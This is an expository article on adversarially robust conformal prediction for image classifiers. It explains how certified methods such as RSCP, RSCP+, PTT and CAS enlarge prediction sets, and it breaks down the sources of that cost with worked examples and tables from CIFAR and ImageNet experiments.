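# The set-size cost of adversarially robust conformal prediction, and what adversarial training does to it

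## Prediction sets, their size, and adversarial inputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the output of a trained classifier to produce a set of labels for each input, called the prediction set. The probability that this set contains the true label, averaged over inputs, is called coverage, and the user picks it in advance, usually 90% or 95%. For a blurry photograph, a classifier alone might output "cat", while conformal prediction might output {cat, fox}.

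The 90% figure depends on the assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to set up the method. Someone who alters an input to mislead the classifier breaks that assumption. Since 2022, researchers have published several methods that maintain the 90% guarantee even for altered inputs, but these methods produce larger sets, which sometimes include every label.

### Split conformal prediction

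Most work on conformal prediction with adversarial inputs uses split conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents it in four steps.

1. Train a classifier, the base model, on one part of the data.
2. Take a second part, the calibration data, and compute a score for the true label of each example. The score is a number that is high when the label fits the input badly according to the model.
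3. Sort the n calibration scores from low to high and take the one at position (1−α)(n+1), rounded up, where 1−α is the target coverage. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every possible label and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose a classifier sorts animal photographs, the target coverage is 80%, and there are nine calibration photographs. The score is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the nine scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.48 for cat and 0.42 for fox, the set is {cat, fox}. If it gives 0.97 for dog, the set is {dog}. If no label reaches 0.40, the set is empty, but the guarantee still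 holds.

The 80% comes from a counting argument. The score of the new photograph's true label and the nine calibration scores come from the same source, so the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It is among the lowest eight, and so at or below the threshold, with probability 8/10. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data points is equally likely, and it works for any model and any score. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, add an upper bound of 1−α plus 1/(n+1) on coverage if no two scores tie. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, coverage is then between 90% and 90.1%.

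Coverage comes from sorting the scores, so even a poor model achieves it. Its high scores raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger. A better method gives smaller sets at equal coverage, and is called more efficient. Size here means the number of labels in a set, averaged over test inputs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) adds a third aim, adaptivity, which means small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs. The aims of small sets and adaptivity can conflict. A method that returns five labels for every image might reach 90% coverage at a modest size, but its sets would not show the user which images were hard.

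### HPS, APS and RAPS

The score in the photograph example, one minus the label's probability, is called HPS (for "homogeneous prediction sets"). *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves that if the probabilities are the true ones, a single cut-off on them gives the smallest average set at a given coverage. Each label added to a set increases its size by one and adds coverage equal to the label's probability, so the way to reach 90% coverage with the smallest average set is to take the most probable labels first, across all inputs at once.

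The same bargain leaves hard inputs badly served. An image on which ten labels each have a probability near 0.1 is an expensive place to buy coverage, and under the cut-off of 0.40 it gets an empty set. Romano and colleagues point out that HPS applies one cut-off to easy and hard inputs alike, and that this hurts even where the model has learned the correct probabilities. Their alternative, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds up probability from the top of the list down to the label:

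APS(x, y) = (total probability of all labels more likely than y) + u × (probability of y)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each input to smooth the jump from one label to the next. If a model gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and u = 0.5, the two scores are as follows.

| Label | Probability | HPS score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
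| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

With an APS threshold of 0.9, the prediction set is {A, B}. For the image with ten labels that each have a probability near 0.1, the same threshold gives a set of nine labels, which reasonably reflects the model's uncertainty.

APS can produce large sets when there are many labels. Far down the list, the probabilities are tiny and their order is mostly noise, so true labels that fall there raise the threshold for every input. RAPS (regularized APS) adds a penalty to the APS score for each place that a label falls below a chosen rank. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran both scores on the same network, a ResNeXt-101, at the same 90% coverage. The average set had 19.7 labels with APS and 2.0 with RAPS. Returning a fixed number of top labels for every image needed 2.4, far fewer than APS.

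Average set size doesn't show how coverage differs between small and large sets. In the same experiments, on a ResNet-152 without the penalty, the rare sets of more than 100 labels contained the true one 97% of the time. With the heaviest penalty, no set had more than five labels, and the largest sets contained the true label only 83% of the time. Overall coverage was still 90% because sets for easy images contained the true label more often. A lighter penalty gave more even coverage than either extreme. These experiments used unaltered photographs, so the score alone can change set size tenfold. A comparison of robust methods therefore has to use the same score throughout to be very informative.

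### Adversarial inputs, norms and radii

An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to make the model err. Researchers limit the size of the change, measured in some norm, to a maximum called the radius. One common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on its 0–255 scale. Another, ℓ2, is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more.

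Papers often use very different radii. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that work on adversarial defence commonly uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, while early work on robust conformal prediction used an ℓ2 radius of 0.125. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so shifting each of them by 8/255 changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about fourteen times 0.125. Small prediction sets at the smaller radius are therefore weak evidence about set size at the larger one.

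Calibration on clean data doesn't guarantee coverage on altered inputs, because the counting argument first requires the new score to come from the same source as the calibration scores. In the photograph example, the threshold of 0.60 was set using nine photographs that nobody had attacked. If an attack lowers the true label's probability from 0.70 to 0.30, the label's score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the label drops out of the set. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a standard network. Ordinary conformal prediction, meaning the split procedure with no allowance for adversaries, met its 90% coverage target on clean images, but its coverage was about 30% on attacked images.

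### Certified sets and attacked calibration

Papers that report "robust" prediction sets make one of two quite different claims. A certified robust set comes with a proof. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, state the requirement as follows. Write X for the clean test input, Y for its true label, C for the prediction set and ε for the radius. Then

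P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1−α for every X̃ that always lies within ε of X.

The attacker may use any method to choose a different change for each input. The probability is an average over inputs, so the certificate does not guarantee 90% coverage for each image. Certified methods meet the requirement by bounding how far a score can move within the radius and including every label that the bound cannot rule out. Several of them get the bound from randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of the input.

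Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that the proof for Gendler and colleagues' method did not cover the procedure as people run it. The proof assumed an exact average over noise, but the program estimated that average from a finite sample, and nothing accounted for the estimation error. The sets were therefore not certified, although they held up well in experiments.

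In attacked calibration, the simpler method, the user picks an attack, applies it to the calibration inputs, and computes the threshold from the resulting scores. If the test inputs have gone through the same attack at the same strength, calibration and test scores again come from the same distribution, so the counting argument holds and coverage is 90%. Coverage is not guaranteed under a different attack.

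Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out what happens when the strengths differ. Coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack, so a user who calibrates against a strong attack and then meets a weak one gets more than 90% and larger sets than necessary. They also asked for which test strengths coverage stays within a tolerance β of the target, say between 87% and 93%. For small attacks the answer is an interval of length

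β / (‖∇f‖ × g),

where ‖∇f‖ is how fast the model's probability for the true label changes with the input, and g is how densely those probabilities crowd around the cut-off. The strength of the calibration attack does not appear in the formula. Calibrating harder moves the interval toward stronger attacks without making it any longer. A model whose probabilities change slowly does get a longer interval, and that is a reason to look at how the model was trained, as well as at the calibration.

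Attacked calibration usually gives smaller sets than a certificate does, because it guards against one attack rather than all of them. Its coverage claim is therefore weaker, by an amount that depends on the attack. If the attack comes close to the worst possible change, the measured coverage may be close to the true worst-case coverage, though nobody can be sure. Massena and colleagues recall that several popular defences against adversarial inputs looked sound until someone tried a better attack.

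### Adversarial training and the standard attacks

Adversarial training changes the base model itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss is a measure of error on the true label. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of training examples, adversarial training first searches for the change δ that most increases the current model's loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Because the worst δ changes with the parameters, it is not obvious that this second step makes progress on the min-max problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, to show that for continuously differentiable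 functions, the gradient at the worst δ gives a descent direction for the min-max problem. In practice, attacks only approximate the worst δ for a neural network, so the accuracy of the inner maximum depends on the attack.

Three attacks recur in the literature. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one full-size step in the direction that raises the loss. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls the result back inside the radius after each one; PGD-100, for example, takes 100 steps. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and succeeds on an input if any of the four does. FGSM takes little compute but is by far the weakest. Qian and Xing used it for both training and testing so that they could cover many attack strengths and datasets. Their experiments are therefore a good check on their theory, but they don't reliably show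 what a determined attacker could do.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. An attack that raises this loss lowers that probability, which raises the HPS score. Such an attack therefore targets the HPS set even if it was not designed for conformal prediction. The loss is less closely tied to the APS score, which depends on the total probability of the labels ranked above the true one.

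TRADES and MART are two common variants of adversarial training. TRADES trains on the clean input and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. The penalty's weight sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. MART uses a similar penalty but gives it more weight on examples where the model assigns the right label a low probability on the clean input. Both were designed to make the top label correct more often under attack. Set size depends on the whole ranking of labels, so improving accuracy under attack does not necessarily make prediction sets smaller.

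### A predictor that ignores its input

These methods can all be compared with a baseline that ignores the input, returning every label with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is 90%, and an attacker cannot lower it because changing the input does not affect the output. The baseline therefore meets the definition of certified robust coverage at every radius and in every norm. Its average set size is 9 labels when there are 10 classes, 90 when there are 100, and 900 when there are 1,000.

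Angelopoulos and colleagues use this predictor in their textbook to show how little a coverage guarantee can mean. It has 90% coverage for every individual input, a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction can offer. They prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee for every possible data distribution must include each label at least 90% of the time, so its sets can be no smaller on average than this predictor's. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version for numerical forecasts, which alternates infinite and empty intervals on a fixed cycle, to show that a coverage measure can look perfect while the sets are useless.

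A certified method with a 90% target and an average of 9.4 labels on CIFAR-10 has therefore done worse than a weighted coin, which averages 9. At a 95% target, this baseline rises to 9.5 labels out of 10. The baseline also assumes that the classes are equally common, as they are in the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If one class makes up 95% of the data, always answering with that class gives 95% coverage under any attack, with one label per set.

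Real methods can produce sets as large as the coin's, or larger. Suppose an attack leaves a ten-class model with nearly equal probabilities everywhere, so that the true label's rank is random. Calibrating APS on attacked inputs then gives a threshold near 0.9 and sets of about nine labels, the same as the coin. If the attack instead makes the model confident in wrong labels and pushes the true one to the bottom of the ranking, the true label's score is close to 1, the threshold rises too, and the sets contain nearly all ten labels.

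## Why a robustness certificate enlarges the sets

Most certified methods prove a limit on how far an attack within the radius can raise a label's score, then include every label whose score could have been at or below the ordinary threshold before the attack. The sets grow because the clean image isn't available. Without it, a label that scores slightly above the threshold because it fits the image badly can't be distinguished from one whose score an attacker raised, so both have to be included.

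The argument comes from Gendler and colleagues. Write τ for the ordinary threshold, and suppose that for every label y, every clean image x and every altered image x̃ within the radius,

S(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y) + M.

The robust set consists of all labels with S(x̃, y) ≤ τ + M. Its guarantee takes three steps.

1. The true label of the clean image has a score of at most τ with probability at least 90%, by the usual counting argument.
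2. Whenever that happens, the same label has a score of at most τ + M on the altered image.
3. The robust set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 90%, whatever the attack.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) generalizes the recipe slightly. It bounds each score directly instead of moving the threshold, so the allowance can differ between images and labels.

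The limit applies to wrong labels as well as the true one, so the robust set contains every label in the clean image's ordinary set. Because the clean image could be any image within the radius, the robust set contains the ordinary sets of all of them. If an animal photograph has the ordinary set {cat, fox}, and changes within the radius would give {fox, dog} or {cat, wolf}, the robust set contains at least cat, fox, dog and wolf. This is true even with an exact limit, and a loose limit adds more labels.

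The recipe is sufficient for robust coverage but not necessary. Coverage has to reach 90% only on average over images, while the recipe protects every label in the ordinary set. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) gets smaller sets by certifying the conformal procedure as a whole instead of each score.

Users also get the larger sets when there is no attack. When Gendler and colleagues ran their method on clean images, coverage exceeded the 90% target and the sets were larger than those the same score gave without the allowance. They suggest running an attack detector first and using robust sets only for the images it flags. This would shrink the average set, but the guarantee would depend on the detector catching every attack that matters.

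### RSCP and the smoothed score

For an ordinary neural network, nobody has a useful value of M. A change to the input too small to see can take a label's probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Gendler and colleagues solved this with randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which replaces the score with a smoother one.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, compute a base score between 0 and 1, such as HPS or APS, and average it over the noise. Call the average p.
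2. Convert p to the smoothed score Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An average of 0.5 becomes 0, and an average of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
3. Calibrate on clean images with this score to get the threshold τ.
4. For a new image, include every label with a smoothed score of at most τ + ε/σ, where ε is the radius in ℓ2.

The smoothed score can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of ℓ2 distance, so M = ε/σ. The worst case is a base score that is 0 on one side of a plane through the space of images and 1 on the other. For an image at distance d from the plane, on the side where the base score is 1, the average over the noise is Φ(d/σ). Moving the image ε farther from the plane raises the average to Φ(d/σ + ε/σ), which raises the smoothed score by exactly ε/σ. No other base score between 0 and 1 with the same average can raise it by more. A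 real network rarely behaves like this step function, so the allowance is usually larger than necessary.

On the original scale from 0 to 1, with ε/σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.60 on the averaged HPS score rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) + 0.5) = 0.77. In the animal example, a label previously needed a probability of at least 0.40, so a set could contain at most two labels. A label now needs an average probability of at least 0.23, so a set can contain up to four.

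Smoothing restores much of the lost coverage even without a raised threshold. With the smoothed HPS score and the ordinary threshold, Gendler and colleagues measured 87% coverage on CIFAR-10 under SmoothAdv, a version of PGD for smoothed models. Without smoothing, coverage under PGD was 27%. Raising the threshold then took coverage slightly above the 90% target. Yan and colleagues, who repeated the RSCP experiment, report 93.5% with HPS and 95.7% with APS. A smaller increase in the threshold would have been enough against this attack, but the certificate must also hold against stronger attacks that might exist.

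The bound also gives a guarantee for the smaller sets produced by the ordinary threshold. Their worst-case coverage is at least the share of calibration scores at or below τ − M, up to a small finite-sample adjustment. On Gendler and colleagues' test data, this guaranteed coverage was lower than the coverage they measured under attack, as expected of a lower bound.

### Excess coverage and the slope at the threshold

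How much does raising the threshold by M cost? Yan and colleagues start with the coverage it adds on clean images. Let F(t) be the probability that the true label of a clean image has a smoothed score of at most t. Calibration chooses τ so that F(τ) = 0.90, ignoring the small finite-sample term. After the increase, coverage is F(τ + M). For small M, a straight line approximates F near τ, which gives

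excess coverage = F(τ + M) − F(τ) ≈ F′(τ) × M.

The slope F′(τ) is the density of true-label scores at the threshold τ. If few of these scores lie just above τ, raising the threshold slightly increases coverage only a little.

Yan and colleagues checked the formula on an artificial two-label problem, where the input is a single number and the label is its sign. The slope at the threshold was 0.79. With M = 0.1, the formula predicts 7.9 percentage points of excess coverage, and the exact value was 8.0. With M = 1, it predicts 79 points, which is impossible because coverage can rise only 10 points above 90%. The 10-point limit did not apply to set size, and the average set grew from 0.90 labels to 1.62 at M = 1.

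The growth in set size can be approximated in a similar way. If G(t) is the average number of labels, true or wrong, with a score of at most t, then raising the threshold adds about G′(τ) × M labels to the average set. Wrong labels with scores just above the threshold τ usually make up most of this growth. On CIFAR-10 with HPS, a radius of 0.125 and σ = 0.25, Yan and colleagues found an average of 1.48 labels with the smoothed score and the ordinary threshold, and 2.11 after raising the threshold. Coverage started at 90%, so true labels can account for at most 0.10 of the 0.63 labels added per image, which means at least five in six of the added labels were wrong.

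By the formula, the sets shrink if M is smaller or if fewer labels score just above the threshold. More smoothing or a tighter bound reduces M. Leaving fewer labels just above the threshold does not require a better ranking of the labels. In ordinary conformal prediction, changing the spacing of the scores without changing their order has no effect on the sets, because the threshold moves with the scores. Once the method adds a fixed M, the spacing matters. Yan and colleagues use this in PTT (post-training transformation), which respaces the base scores before smoothing.

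### The sampling correction in RSCP+

The proof for RSCP does not bound the error in estimating the average over the noise. Gendler and colleagues left that bound to future work, and their CIFAR experiments used 256 noisy copies per image. The threshold depends on all the calibration images, so if each score's error is bounded separately, all the bounds must hold at once. Yan and colleagues give an example with 10,000 calibration images and a bound that holds for each with 99.9% confidence. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

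Their method, RSCP+, avoids this by using the estimated average itself as the score. The estimate is random because it comes from 256 random copies, but the program computes calibration and test scores in the same way, so the counting argument still holds, as it does for APS with its random number u. The exact average now matters only for the test image, where it links the estimate for the clean version to the estimate for the altered one.

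Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, supplies the two links. For N copies and scores between 0 and 1, the estimate falls below the exact average by more than

b = √(−ln β / (2N))

with probability at most β, and the same holds for an error in the other direction. Suppose the clean image's estimated score is at most τ. Then, with high probability, its exact average is at most τ + b. The attack can raise this to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ), and the estimate for the altered image exceeds the new average by at most b. RSCP+ therefore includes every label whose estimated score is at most

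Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ) + b.

Here τ is on the scale from 0 to 1. Each link can fail with probability β, so the calibration target is 90% + 2β. With β = 0.001, the value Yan and colleagues chose, the target is 90.2%, which hardly affects the sets.

The two b terms affect them much more. With β = 0.001 and N = 256, b is √(6.91/512) = 0.116. If ε/σ = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5, adding the first b gives 0.616, the allowance for the radius raises this to 0.787, and the second b raises it to 0.90. Without the b terms, the cut-off would have been 0.69. The table gives the final cut-off for several thresholds.

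| Threshold τ | Radius only | Radius and N = 4,096 | Radius and N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | every label |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | every label | every label |

No score exceeds 1, so a cut-off of 1 or more includes every label. With 256 copies, the cut-off reaches 1 when the threshold is about 0.64 or higher. With 4,096 copies, b shrinks to 0.029 and the threshold has to be about 0.89 or higher. The allowance for the radius can't raise the cut-off to 1 on its own, because Φ always stays below 1.

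Small increases in the cut-off can enlarge the sets a great deal when it is already close to 1. If a model gives the right label an average probability of 0.9 in a ten-class problem, the other nine labels share 0.1, and their HPS scores average 0.99. Most wrong labels on most images score within a few hundredths of 1, so sets can stay fairly small as the cut-off rises to 0.95, then grow to include all ten labels by the time it reaches 1.

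Yan and colleagues applied RSCP+ to the unmodified HPS and APS scores at a 90% target. They used a radius of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet, and set σ to twice the radius. The table compares the average set sizes with those of RSCP, which has no valid certificate.

| Dataset | RSCP with HPS | RSCP with APS | RSCP+ with either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 10 |
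| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 16.6 | 51.7 | 1,000 |

Every RSCP+ set contained every label, so even the weighted coin gives smaller sets. The sets still contained every label after Yan and colleagues added 500 images to the calibration set, so a shortage of calibration data was not the cause.

The arithmetic above explains these results fairly well. If a model ranks the true label first on fewer than 90% of images, then on more than 10% of them another label is at least as probable, so the true label's probability is at most 0.5. Its HPS score on those images is at least 0.5, which means the threshold for 90% coverage is also at least 0.5. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the model trained for σ = 0.25 was right 75% of the time. Its threshold therefore very likely started above 0.5, where the cut-off is already 0.90. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding accuracy was 51%, which pushes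 the threshold higher still. The APS threshold starts high for a different reason. When a model's probabilities are correct, the true label's APS score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 90% threshold is 0.9 before smoothing.

A sharper inequality helps only a little. The program can measure how much a score varies between noisy copies of the image it is given, and Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller error bound when that variation is low. With 256 copies, the second b falls from 0.116 to 0.070 for a label whose score never varies. The first b stays at 0.116 because it applies to the clean image, which nobody can sample. This raises the lowest threshold that gives full sets from 0.64 to 0.72. Even with Bernstein's inequality, Yan and colleagues still got sets containing all ten labels on CIFAR-10 at every noise level they tried, from σ = 0.125 to σ = 1.

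Using more copies helps keep the sets small. Zargarbashi and colleagues corrected RSCP with their own procedure and used 10,000 copies per image. On CIFAR-10, the sets grew quickly with the radius but reached nearly all ten labels only at large radii. This suggests that the full sets at a radius of 0.125 are due in good part to using only 256 copies and do not show a general limit on certified prediction.

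### Four parts of the cost

The extra labels come from a less accurate base model, a noisier score, the allowance for the radius and the correction for sampling. The figures for CIFAR-10 with HPS, at a radius of 0.125 and σ = 0.25, show roughly how many labels each one adds.

| Stage | Average set size | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction, model trained on clean images | about 1.0 | – |
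| Model trained on noisy images, smoothed score | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold raised for the radius | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Correction for 256 copies | 10 | 7.9 |

The value of 1.0 is an estimate based on the 89.9% accuracy that Gendler and colleagues report for the model trained on clean images. At that accuracy, returning only the top label would give almost 90% coverage.

**The base model is less accurate.** RSCP needs a model that can classify noisy images, and training for this lowers accuracy. With noise of σ = 0.25 in both training and testing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.9% to 75.2%. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, it fell from 75.7% to 61.0%. A model that makes more errors has a higher threshold, and so larger sets, even without an attacker.

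Averaging over noise also blurs the difference between labels. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on 70% of the noisy copies. On the other 30%, it gives the right label 0.05 and one particular wrong label 0.95. The right label's average is 0.68. The wrong label's average is at least 0.28, which is enough to enter the set under the cut-off of 0.77. Scoring a single clear copy would probably have excluded it.

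Training on noisy images reduces the blur but lowers accuracy. Gendler and colleagues tried RSCP without this training on CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.125. The base model kept its accuracy on clean images, but its scores on noisy copies were so poor that the average set had 9 of the 10 labels, as many as with the weighted coin.

**The allowance for the radius** is the increase of ε/σ in the threshold. How much it enlarges the sets depends on how many labels have scores just above the threshold. A larger σ reduces the allowance but makes the model less accurate and the score noisier. The next table lists the RSCP set sizes that Yan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.125, alongside the accuracy that Gendler and colleagues found for models trained and tested with the same amount of noise.

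| σ | Allowance ε/σ | Accuracy on noisy images | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 | 81.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 75.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 63.8% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 48.0% | 3.8 |

From the top row to the bottom, the allowance shrinks to an eighth of its value and the sets nearly double in size. The best σ varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues got the smallest sets when σ was about twice the radius.

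A larger radius therefore enlarges the sets even when σ grows in proportion and the allowance stays the same. With ε/σ fixed at 0.5, the average RSCP set on CIFAR-10 had 2.1 labels at a radius of 0.125, 3.3 at 0.25 and 5.8 at 0.5. This growth comes from the added noise, which lowers accuracy and blurs the scores, so a comparison that reports only the allowance would miss it.

**The correction for sampling.** Sampling more copies shrinks this correction without changing the model, but halving b takes four times as many copies. The size of the correction also depends on how a method divides its permitted error. RSCP+ has to bound only the true label's score, while some later certificates divide the error among all the calibration images and all the classes, which weakens each bound when there are many classes. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single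 Binary Certificate*, found that one such certificate, with 2,000 copies per image, returned every ImageNet label at a 90% target. Its sets were far smaller without the correction. For attacks measured in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, they use a kind of smoothing whose average can be computed exactly, so no correction is needed.

The number of labels that each of the four parts adds depends on the parts before it. For example, the correction for 256 copies raises a threshold of 0.30 to a cut-off of 0.73, which leaves the sets small, but it raises a threshold of 0.70 to a cut-off that includes every label. A base model with a lower threshold can therefore shrink the sets far more after the correction than in ordinary conformal prediction.

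## How large certified sets are, and how tighter bounds shrink them

Yan and colleagues found that RSCP+ produced sets containing all ten labels on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.125. They reduced the average to 2.3 labels without retraining the base model. By 2025, a certified method averaged 3.5 labels at a radius of 0.5 on the same dataset. Both results use ResNet-110 networks trained on noisy images, so the progress came from tighter bounds on what an attack can do and less conservative corrections for sampling.

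### Fewer scores near the threshold

Yan and colleagues transform the base scores before smoothing them. Their transformation, PTT, leaves fewer scores just above the threshold. The certificate still holds because the limit of ε/σ on the smoothed score applies to any base score between 0 and 1. Transforming the smoothed score directly could break that limit.

The transformation has two steps.

1. Take 500 labelled images that play no part in calibration and score their true labels. Replace every later score with its rank among these 500, divided by 500. The scores of true labels then lie evenly between 0 and 1.
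2. Put the rank s through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(s−b)/T)), with b = 0.9 for a 90% target and T = 1/400.

A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02, a rank of 0.90 becomes 0.5, and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.98, so nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. The density of true-label scores at the middle of the curve falls from 1 to 4T, or 0.01. Averaged over the noise, a label's score is roughly the share of noisy copies on which it fits worse than 90% of true labels do.

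PTT keeps the order of the base scores, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly changed the average set size at the ordinary threshold, from 1.48 labels to 1.47. But raising the threshold to account for the radius added 0.63 labels without PTT and only 0.31 with it. In the artificial two-label problem, PTT reduced the average set size at the raised threshold from 1.62 labels to 0.92.

PTT is not guaranteed to make the sets smaller. Yan and colleagues constructed a score for which it makes them slightly larger, 0.529 labels instead of 0.525 at a 50% coverage target, but they saw no such case in their image experiments. The next table gives the average set sizes for RSCP+ with 256 noisy copies per image.

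| Dataset and radius | Without PTT | PTT with HPS | PTT with APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.125 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.125 | 100 | 26.1 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 94.7 |

### Less error from sampling

With Hoeffding's inequality, PTT with HPS still returned all 1,000 labels on ImageNet. Replacing that inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound cut the average set size to 59.1 labels. With APS, the same change cut the average from 94.7 to 70.9.

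This small change in the bound can have such a large effect because the sets abruptly grow to include every label, at a threshold of about 0.64 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.72 with Bernstein's. The ImageNet threshold with HPS evidently fell between these values.

It was also close to the upper limit. Yan and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, and the standard deviation across splits was 135.9, more than twice the average set size of 59.1. These figures are consistent with one split returning all 1,000 labels for every image and the other 49 averaging about 40. The CIFAR-100 result with HPS, an average of 26.1 with a standard deviation of 15.5, is consistent with two splits returning all 100 labels and the rest averaging about 23. Someone who calibrates once would therefore get either fairly useful sets or useless ones, depending on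 which images happen to be in the calibration data.

More noisy copies reduce both the average and this risk. The table shows the effect on PTT with HPS, and the ImageNet column also uses the Bernstein bound. The bottom row is for RSCP with PTT. Its sets have no valid certificate, but they indicate how small the sets could get with unlimited sampling.

| Copies per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
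|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | – | 40.0 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.29 | 26.1 | 59.1 |
| 512 | 2.09 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.95 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| 2,048 | 1.87 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 1.82 | – | – |
| No correction | 1.78 | 10.8 | 8.5 |

With 1,024 copies, sampling error accounts for fewer than two labels on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The often-quoted set sizes of 26 and 59 therefore result mostly from using only 256 copies. However, each prediction then takes 1,024 passes through the network, which is too much computation for many uses.

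### Using the whole distribution of scores

RSCP and PTT bound the effect of an attack using only a label's average score over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) use the whole distribution of scores over the noise in a method called CAS, for CDF-aware sets. (A CDF, or cumulative distribution function, gives the share of values at or below each level.)

Suppose a label's score averages 0.5 over the noise, and ε/σ = 0.5. RSCP bounds the average under attack at 0.69, however the scores vary. An attack can reach this bound in the worst case, where the score is 0 on half the noisy copies and 1 on the other half, by raising the share of ones from 50% to 69%. If the scores are instead 0.4 and 0.6, the same shift raises the average only to 0.54. CAS accounts for how the scores vary by dividing their range into bins, bounding how much probability an attack can move past each boundary, and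 adding up the results.

CAS gains most when a label's score varies little between noisy copies. It gains almost nothing on scores that PTT has pushed to 0 or 1, because the average then determines the whole distribution. In the 2024 experiments that did not correct for sampling, its advantage over RSCP grew with the radius and reached a factor of two or three at larger radii on ImageNet.

CAS can also allow for the radius on the calibration images instead of the test image. For each calibration image, it computes the highest score that an attack could give the true label, then sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. The counting argument also applies to worst-case scores, so the worst-case score of a new image's true label is at or below the threshold with probability 90%. No actual attack can raise the label's score above its worst case, so the test image needs no further allowance.

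Bounding scores at calibration saves computation because it takes one bound per calibration image, whereas bounding at test time takes one per label for every new image, or 1,000 for each ImageNet photograph. It also helps with sampling error, because the clean calibration images are available and the program can measure how their scores vary. The drawback is that CAS has to divide its permitted error among all the calibration images and labels, which is why its ImageNet sets contained every label with 2,000 copies.

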